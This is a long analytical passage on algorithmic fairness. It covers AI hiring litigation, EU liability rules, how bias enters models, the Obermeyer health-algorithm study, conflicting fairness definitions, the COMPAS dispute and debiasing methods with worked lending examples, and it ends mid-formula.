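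Workday now cites gaps in the evidence in its defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court on 10 November to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would count against the plaintiffs if it holds up, but it is based on applicants' memories rather than logs. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

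Employers cannot assume that the provider will be held liable instead of them. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if employers don't keep data on how a tool affects different groups, a plaintiff or agency may infer that the tool harmed one of those groups. It advises employers to negotiate access to scores and bias tests before signing a contract with a provider. If missing records count against whoever should have kept them, companies have a reason to log and test, though the privilege ruling also gives them a reason to hide what they find.

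### Liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, includes a similar rule about missing evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour. The patient must normally prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed her. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.

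The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this can include failing to build in the logging that the law requires. If the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove her case, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules partly solve the problem of opacity, because the patient does not have to explain how a neural network reached its answer.

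The directive does not help the refused borrower, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped in such cases by allowing courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A borrower who suspects discrimination can still use existing equality law, but she has to find facts that point to discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the lender.

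Contracts can also move liability away from the company that understands the system best. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. For a credit model, the lender would still be responsible for matters it controls, such as the cut-off.

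## Where bias comes from and why fairness definitions conflict

An auditor can measure the difference in how often a lender refuses two groups of applicants, but someone still has to decide whether that difference is unjustified. The answer depends partly on the cause. The lender's records may misrepresent one group, the outcome its model predicts may be a poor measure of what the lender wants to know, or one group may really be less likely to repay. Even people who agree on the cause can disagree about whether the model is fair, because a model can meet one common definition of fairness while failing another, and it usually cannot meet them all.

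### How bias gets into a model

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of 950 older borrowers and 50 younger ones. An adjustment that corrects ten mistakes about older borrowers and adds five about younger ones reduces the total number of errors, so training will favour it. The error rate falls by about one percentage point for older borrowers and rises by ten for younger ones. Small samples also produce chance patterns that a model can learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so its model gives the next applicant named Jamila a lower score because of her name. Collecting more records of the people affected would reduce both problems.

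Adding more records does not help if the label, the outcome a model learns to predict, is wrong. The label often stands in for something harder to measure. A police force that wants to predict crime has records only of the crimes it knows about, and officers find more crime where they look harder. An employer that wants to predict good work may have only supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice.

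Past decisions can also distort the records the next model learns from. Suppose the east and west of a city each have 100 burglaries a year, but the police send 60 per cent of their patrols to the east and record burglaries in proportion, 30 in the east and 20 in the west. A model trained on those records would recommend the same split of patrols, and next year's records would seem to confirm it. If the police responded by moving even more patrols to the east, the gap in recorded burglaries would grow, although both areas have the same number of burglaries. Similarly, a lender whose model wrongly refuses nearly everyone from one district will collect few repayment records that could expose the mistake.

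### When cost stood in for illness

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital, along with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

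At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

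The program did not use race as an input. It produced the gap because its label was the patient's medical costs in the following year, which the hospital treated as a measure of need. It predicted costs almost equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, Black patients trust the health system less, and some doctors treat them differently. A model that predicts Black patients' costs accurately will therefore underestimate their needs.

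To test this, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

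A developer could have defended any of these labels, yet the choice among them could nearly double the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent there would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This result shows that developers can remove much of a bias by changing what a model predicts, without any special fairness technique. The researchers assumed, as the health systems did, that the sickest patients would gain most from the extra help, but the study does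 not show which patients would have.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

The hospital program was biased even though its developers had left race out. Proxies can bias lending in the same way. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 50 in A and 20 in B would default. The lender deletes group membership from its records but keeps the applicants' districts. In group A, 80 people live in the north and 20 in the south, while in group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. If each group's default rate is the same in both districts, 44 of the 100 applicants in the north would default and 26 of the 100 in the south.

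A model trained on districts alone would give every northerner a risk of 44 per cent and every southerner 26 per cent. If the lender refused anyone above 35 per cent, it would turn away 80 people in A and 20 in B without knowing anyone's group. The deletion also harms the members of B who live in the north, because the model scores them at 44 per cent when their true default rate is 20 per cent.

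A lender that removes every proxy may have no data left. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe a parole model that leaves out ethnicity but counts previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. They say this can force researchers to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that equal results do not prove that proxies are harmless. A model may favour a group because of one input and penalise it because of another. These effects can cancel out on average while individuals still face different rules.

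Keeping the protected attribute can make a model fairer. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model with access to race can count unstable housing only where it is informative, whereas a model without it must apply one average weight to everybody. Developers often avoid using race because they think discrimination law forbids it, but Hellman argues that American constitutional law does not rule out every use of race.

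### Six definitions of fairness

A lender needs a definition of fairness to check whether a model is fair. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender refuses an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would default, and Y = 0 means they would repay. P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the lender refuses, and further conditions after the bar narrow the group.

**Demographic parity** requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group:

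P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The impact ratio in New York's hiring law measures how far a tool departs from demographic parity. American employment guidance uses a looser version, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The main objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect model would violate it if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would default. A lender that refused only the 50 future defaulters in A and the 20 in B would violate it even though the lender made no mistakes.

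**Equalised odds** requires the same error rates in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

The top line compares false positive rates, the share of good payers whom the lender refuses. The bottom line compares the share of defaulters whom the lender catches, which is one minus the false negative rate. A perfect model passes this test, but so can a model that relies on facts that result from injustice. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay a loan, and comparing error rates does not reveal this.

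**Equal precision**, which the literature also calls predictive parity, requires refusals to be right equally often:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

**Calibration** applies to the score S that the model produces before the lender applies its cut-off. For every possible score s, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

If the model gives people a 30 per cent risk, 30 per cent of them should default, whichever group they belong to.

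**Individual fairness**, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups. If p(x) is the probability that the lender refuses someone with inputs x, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, it requires

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Similar applicants must therefore have similar chances. The difficulty is choosing the distance d. If discrimination has held back some people's careers, two equally reliable applicants may have very different salaries, and a distance based on salary would allow the lender to treat them differently.

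**Counterfactual fairness**, proposed by Kusner and colleagues in 2017, asks whether an applicant would have got the same decision if she had belonged to the other group. For an applicant from group A with inputs x, it requires

P(D = 1 as a member of A | x, A) = P(D = 1 as a member of B | x, A)

This takes more than editing one entry on her application, because membership of group A may have affected her income or where she lives, and those inputs have to change as well. To work out how, the lender needs a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others. Kusner and Loftus use the example of a visa system in which people's country of origin influences their religion, but neither affects their type of work. A rule that considers only their work then gives the same answer whatever their religion. Several diagrams can fit the same data, however, so the lender needs experiments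 or expert knowledge to choose between them. Experiments may underestimate discrimination, because researchers can easily change the name on an application but few other aspects of ethnicity.

The four group definitions are also hard to check in small groups. If a lender has only 20 good payers who are young and from a minority, one more refusal raises their false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara found that ordinary audits of such small groups often report violations that are only noise, while fixed thresholds can miss real differences in large groups. An auditor should therefore report how uncertain each rate is.

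### Why one model cannot satisfy them all

Suppose the lender now uses better inputs than the district, and its new model refuses 50 applicants in A and 20 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Refused | 50 | 20 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Missed defaults | 20% | 20% |
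| Good payers refused | 20% | 5% |

The lender can say that 80 per cent of its refusals are correct in each group. A reliable applicant from A can reply that she was four times as likely to be refused as a reliable applicant from B. Both statements are true, and the lender could have produced this result while treating the groups the same way.

The reason is an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived for risk scores in criminal justice. Let p be a group's base rate. For every 100 applicants, 100p would default, and the lender catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision is PPV, then each correct refusal comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the 100(1 − p) good payers gives the false positive rate:

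FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. If a model makes mistakes and has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ.

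The lender can decide which of the three figures will differ. It could bring A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent and keep precision at 80 per cent, but it would then catch only 10 of A's 50 defaulters. It could also equalise both error rates by refusing another 12 good payers in B, but that would cut precision in B to 50 per cent and help nobody in A. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ is sometimes the best option, for instance by setting different cut-offs for the two groups. A more accurate model could improve all the figures, but the conflict would remain unless the model made no mistakes.

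Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who would default get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who would repay get the same average score in both groups.

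The theorem is that a model can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Call the average score of defaulters a and the average score of good payers b. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a)

If defaulters score 0.6 on average and good payers 0.2, this holds only for a group in which one person in three defaults. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy it only if prediction is perfect, with every defaulter scoring 1 and every good payer scoring 0. If the base rates are equal, the lender can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that score is useless for telling applicants apart.

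Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can come close to meeting the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human judgment, so a lender would face the same conflict if it went back to using loan officers. But weaker conditions may still be compatible. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes one that keeps some of the useful properties of calibration and does not conflict with equalised odds, even when predictions are imperfect and base rates differ.

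### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. It also reported that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its ratings were equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated.

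Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, counting scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Her analysis puts the false positive rate at about 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, which supports ProPublica. It also supports Northpointe, since 59 per cent of the white defendants rated high risk reoffended within two years and the figure for Black defendants was similar. Both sides could be right because the recorded rate of reoffending was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants. Matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

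The conflict was therefore unavoidable, but it can still cause harm. Suppose a court sent everyone rated high risk to prison for a year and released everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend on average over two and a half months longer in prison than white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and current charge. COMPAS has no question about race, so the remaining gap may come from proxies for it.

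Both sides also relied on a doubtful label. The records cover only people who came to the attention of the police, and many offenders never do. Chouldechova cites figures showing that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If officers are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and both the error rates and the precision are unreliable. Calibration against a biased label is weak evidence of fairness, as the hospital program showed.

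### Whether unequal errors are unfair

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven group definitions from the literature, including the four above, and argues that calibration is the only one that fairness might require. Hedden rejects the conclusion that most predictions about people are bound to be unfair to somebody, which would follow if every definition were a requirement of fairness.

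The argument uses an imaginary case in which each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are assigned at random to two rooms. A program uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
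| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12, of which 9 correctly | 10, of which 6 correctly |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 30% | 40% |
| Heads missed | 10% | 40% |

Nobody could make better predictions than the program, and it ignores the rooms. It still violates ten of the eleven fairness definitions, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves.

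This is a good argument against treating equal error rates as a strict requirement, since one clear exception refutes such a requirement. The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not show that fairness requires it either. Hedden argues for that separately, on the grounds that if a score of 30 per cent meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, anyone using the score would have to interpret it differently depending on the person's group.

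Calibration on its own permits some very crude models. If half of group A and a fifth of group B default on loans, a lender could give everyone in A a risk score of 50 per cent and everyone in B a score of 20 per cent. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 35 per cent the lender would refuse all of A and none of B. The statistician Sharad Goel warns in an abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Goel also criticises equal error rates, because enforcing them can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Hedden does not claim that calibration is sufficient, and allows that fairness may also forbid using group membership or proxies for it. Hedden would sooner use group membership than give up calibration if no other information were available, but that does not excuse a lender that could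 look at applicants' repayment records.

Other critics doubt that the coin example carries over to people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, which holds that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's risk from how other people with similar records behaved. A reliable applicant can object to being judged by other people's defaults, but nobody in Hedden's rooms has a similar complaint.

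According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argued in 2025 that calibration does not achieve what Hedden wants from it. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, so a score might be calibrated for men and women, and for older and younger people, but not for young women. Only a perfectly accurate model could be calibrated for every possible group, so an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing whichever group one considers. The philosopher Benjamin Eva, who also defends a statistical definition, says that usually only socially significant groups matter, such as those based on race and sex. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes fairness depend on social facts that the coin example leaves out.

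Hellman objects that calibration and equal precision concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. A judge needs to know what a high score means, but that doesn't settle what to do with the defendant. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that would rather jail ten harmless people than release one dangerous person has made a moral judgment about the two errors, and it should make the same judgment for Black and white defendants. If the ratio differs between the groups, that suggests the court is weighing the errors differently for each.

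Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as a reason for suspicion, because the ratio also depends on the base rates. The lender's model makes equal numbers of both kinds of error within each group, ten of each in A and four of each in B. But because the base rates differ, dividing the rate at which it refuses good payers by the rate at which it misses defaulters gives 1 for A and 0.25 for B, which could suggest that the lender cares less about reliable applicants in A. An auditor who finds unequal ratios should therefore check whether the data are biased or the inputs work badly for one group before concluding that the lender values the groups differently. Babic and Johnson King took a related view in 2025, arguing that fairness requires equal care for each group and that a difference in the ratio is initial evidence that such care is missing.

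Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but still thinks the harm from errors matters. If a wrongful refusal does more damage in group A, perhaps because people there have fewer savings to fall back on, the lender should require a higher risk score before refusing them. How a score is used also matters. If a court used COMPAS to offer people help with housing instead of sending them to prison, a higher false positive rate would bring Black defendants more help, and few people would object on their behalf.

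Long and Hedden disagree less than they first appear to, because Hedden also accepts that an institution may need different cut-offs to act fairly on a fair prediction. A lender's most defensible approach is to require calibrated scores, so that everyone knows what the scores mean, and then to justify its cut-off by how each kind of error harms the people in each group. Unequal error rates are a reason to investigate, and the lender should have to explain them.

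### Injustice outside the model

Some critics think this debate starts from a mistaken premise. Green and Hu wrote in 2018 that treating a conflict between statistics as a conflict within fairness itself is "mistaking the map for the territory". Every statistical definition takes people's circumstances as given. If employers discriminate against group A, its members may default more often because they earn less, and a calibrated model will give them higher risk scores. The lender then adds to their disadvantage by refusing them credit, even though its risk estimates are correct.

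Disadvantage can also make it hard to tell who is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Grant that poor people who would repay their loans often lack the features that predict repayment, such as an address in a wealthy area, so they struggle to show that they differ from neighbours who would default. Lazar and Stone conclude from this kind of injustice that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. A lender could act on this standard by using records of rent payments as evidence of reliability for people who have never had a loan.

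Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic objection to the definitions themselves. To compare people who differ only in sex, a researcher has to decide which other facts to hold fixed. Suppose a hiring model favours applicants who studied mathematics, and more men than women did. If society steers boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, that difference is arguably part of what it means to be a man or a woman there, and a model that rewards it is not ignoring sex, even if it seems to be. This objection is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which depends on imagining the same person in a different group. It is less of a problem for simple comparisons of error rates, although an auditor still has to defend the categories used.

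Hedden agrees that an unjust society can make using a fair model unjust, but thinks the remedy may be to change something other than the model. A city that introduces a congestion charge can compensate poorer drivers through lower income tax and leave the charge as it is. Similarly, a government could respond to unequal default rates with measures against discrimination at work. This does not help a refused applicant if the government does nothing, and a lender cannot assume that somebody else will repair the harm. On the other hand, a lender that approves people who are very likely to default may leave them with debts they cannot pay.

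Statistical measures can also help expose structural injustice. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital program with a calibration test. The program passed when they compared its scores with costs but failed when they compared them with illness. They could choose the second comparison only because they knew that Black patients often get less care than they need.

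## Debiasing methods and the definition each one enforces

The manufacturer of the hospital program removed most of its bias by changing what the program predicted. If the label is sound and an unjustified gap remains, developers can use a debiasing algorithm, which alters the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. Each algorithm enforces a particular definition of fairness. The common definitions conflict when base rates differ, so a lender's choice of algorithm also determines which applicants will bear the model's mistakes.

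The 200 applicants from the earlier example show how this happens.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 10 | 4 |

### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, proposed a method that makes some training records count for more than others. For each combination of group g and outcome y, the developer computes

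weight(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the expected share of records in the combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Half the applicants belong to A and 35 per cent of all applicants default, so the expected share of defaulters from A is 17.5 per cent. The actual share is 25 per cent, which gives a weight of 0.7. During training, a mistake about one of these people counts as 0.7 of a mistake.

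| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| A, repay | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| B, default | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, repay | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

Both groups now have a default rate of 35 per cent, so inferring an applicant's group no longer improves the model's predictions. The method aims for demographic parity, which requires equal refusal rates. It fully achieves this for the lender that knew only its applicants' districts. That lender's model had estimated a risk of 44 per cent for northerners and 26 per cent for southerners, only because more of group A lived in the north. With the new weights, the estimate is 35 per cent for both districts.

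Reweighing can also have no effect. Suppose the model's only input is whether someone has missed a payment, and in both groups 80 per cent of future defaulters have missed one, against 20 per cent of good payers. Then 50 people in A and 32 in B have missed a payment. With or without the weights, 68 per cent of those with a missed payment default and 12 per cent of the rest do, so the model refuses the same 50 and 32 people. Reweighing stops a proxy from standing in for group membership, but it leaves gaps caused by inputs that predict default equally well within each group. A developer therefore has to measure the result, as Amsterdam did after it reweighed the data for a welfare-fraud model.

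### Changing the training

Adversarial debiasing, from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), trains two models against each other. The predictor estimates who will default. The adversary sees the predictor's output and tries to guess the applicant's group. At each step the adversary improves its guesses, and the predictor then moves its weights against the direction

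∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's error and L_A is the adversary's. The first term reduces the predictor's error. The second removes any part of that step that would also reduce the adversary's error. The third, scaled by α, increases the adversary's error.

The fairness definition depends on what information the adversary is given. If it is given only the lender's decisions, it does best by predicting A for everyone refused and B for everyone approved, which is right for 130 of the 200 applicants. Once the refusal rates are equal, it can do no better than chance, so this version pushes towards demographic parity. For equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, the adversary is also told who defaulted. Among defaulters, the decisions don't help it, since the lender refuses 80 per cent in each group. Among the 130 good payers, it would be right for about 80 by always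 predicting B and about 86 by using the decisions, a small advantage that the predictor has to remove.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let the developer state the definition as an explicit limit. To keep the gap in false positive rates below ε, for example, their algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × (FPR in A − FPR in B − ε)

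where λ is the price of exceeding the limit. The algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if the gap is too large, converts the new price into a cost for each kind of mistake, and trains again. It ends with a collection of models and picks one at random for each applicant, so two people with identical files may get different answers. The same procedure can enforce demographic parity or equalised odds.

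With λ at 0.1, refusing a good payer in A counts as 1.4 mistakes, while refusing one in B counts as 0.75 because it narrows the gap. With λ at 0.4, refusing a good payer in B counts as zero mistakes, and at any higher λ it improves the algorithm's score.

### Adjusting the decisions

A lender can also keep the model unchanged and adjust how it uses the output. To reach demographic parity in the example, it could refuse 20 people in each group by approving 30 of the 50 it had refused in A. If the model gives only yes/no decisions and the lender picks the 30 at random, about 24 of them will default. Missed defaults in A would then rise from 10 to 34, and 6 more good payers would get loans. If the model gives detailed scores, the lender could set a separate cut-off for A and approve the 30 people with the lowest risk, which would usually lead to fewer defaults.

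*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses such adjustments to enforce equalised odds, or a weaker condition called equal opportunity, which here would compare only how good payers are treated. For a yes/no model, the method sets two probabilities for each group: the chance of refusing someone the model would refuse, and the chance of refusing someone it would approve. It chooses the values that equalise the error rates across groups while making the fewest mistakes.

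The best solution for the lender leaves its decisions in group A unchanged. In group B, it randomly approves 4 per cent of the people the model would refuse and randomly refuses 16 per cent of those it would approve. On average, this produces the outcome described earlier, in which the error rates are equal but the lender refuses 12 more good payers in B and its precision there falls to 50 per cent. Detailed scores would reduce the need for random selection, but equalised odds would still limit the lender to the accuracy it can reach in the group its model predicts worst.

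### Levelling down

Twelve reliable applicants in B lost their loans and nobody in A gained one. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by worsening outcomes for the better-off group without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that debiasing methods do this by default. Researchers usually measure fairness as the size of a gap between groups, and an algorithm that minimises this gap does not favour raising one group's outcomes over lowering the other's.

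Published results support this. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The original model missed 45 per cent of the high-earning women and 37 per cent of the high-earning men. After debiasing it missed 45 and 43 per cent, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) applied existing methods to image classifiers, and accuracy fell for every group, including the one the methods were supposed to help. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell most for the group that had been best served.

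The moral objection comes from Derek Parfit, who pointed out that anyone who values equality for its own sake seems committed to saying that blinding the sighted would be, in one way, an improvement. Some egalitarians, including Larry Temkin, accept this but answer that equality is one value among several and that blinding people would still be wrong overall. Their position is coherent, but it doesn't help a developer whose algorithm weighs only the gap and the error rate.

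A better reply is that some goods are scarce, so worsening one group's position frees something for another. If the lender had money for a fixed number of loans, refusing more people in B would let it approve more in A, and the objection would be much weaker. Hardt and colleagues argue instead that equalised odds moves the burden of poor predictions from the badly predicted group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. A lender that must turn away profitable customers in B until it can recognise reliable ones in A may well start looking at rent payments. But the twelve applicants bear part of that burden too, and they get nothing if the lender decides better data are too expensive.

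Equal treatment can also matter because of what unequal treatment expresses, even if nobody gains materially from ending it. This argument is easily abused. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after courts had ordered the city to desegregate. The closure treated all residents equally by denying everyone the pools, but it still insulted Black residents.

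Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group and improving results for any group that falls below it. Suppose the lender decides to refuse at most 10 per cent of good payers in either group. B already meets this standard, but in A the lender would have to approve 5 more good payers. If it can only choose at random from the people it refused, it would have to approve 25 more people, of whom 20 would default. Levelling up therefore also harms the lender and the people who take loans they cannot repay. It is still easier to defend than refusing the twelve, because somebody benefits and the lender has to say openly how much harm to good payers it considers acceptable.

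### What debiasing costs in accuracy

Estimates of the cost of debiasing vary widely, partly because researchers enforce different definitions of fairness. Hardt and colleagues simulated lending with the credit scores of about 300,000 Americans, assuming that the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82 per cent chance of repaying. They compared each lending policy with the most profitable one, which has no fairness condition and sets a separate cut-off for each racial group.

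| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people, such as housing inspections and mental health outreach to people who have been in jail. In each case, a model ranks the candidates and the agency works down the list. The researchers adjusted how many people came from each group so that the list reached the same share of those in need in every group. Fairness improved substantially, and the share of people on the list who needed help hardly changed.

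These findings are compatible. When the number of places is fixed, the adjustment swaps people just above the cut-off for people just below it, who often have nearly the same estimated need. But equalising the refusal rates of groups with very different credit scores means approving people far below the cut-off. An agency with limited places has little excuse for not trying the adjustment, while a lender cannot assume it will lose as little.

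Broader comparisons are less encouraging. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks, using several measures of fairness and performance. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46 per cent of the scenarios and significantly reduced performance in 53 per cent. Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of the scenarios. Even the best method beat the others in only 30 per cent. A developer who uses a debiasing method without measuring the result has little reason to expect an improvement.

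In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) argue that many comparisons of debiasing methods have been unfair. Researchers often started from models of different quality or allowed the methods to leave different amounts of inequality. After correcting for this across thousands of models trained on tabular data, Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting the decisions of an accurate model, a method Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, matched or beat every other method they tested. Hardt co-wrote both papers, but the result is also plausible in principle, because training can focus on accuracy and leave fairness to a separate step.

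Every such figure also depends on the label. If records understate one group's repayment or illness, a debiased model may score worse against those records while making better decisions. Making the hospital program fairer to Black patients would have made it less accurate at predicting cost, but that lost accuracy would not have harmed the patients.

### Effects on later applications

A fairness condition can also harm the group it is meant to help, as Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, while one who defaults gets a worse one. If ρ is the chance that an applicant repays, the expected change in score from a loan is

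change = ρ × gain + (1 − ρ) × loss

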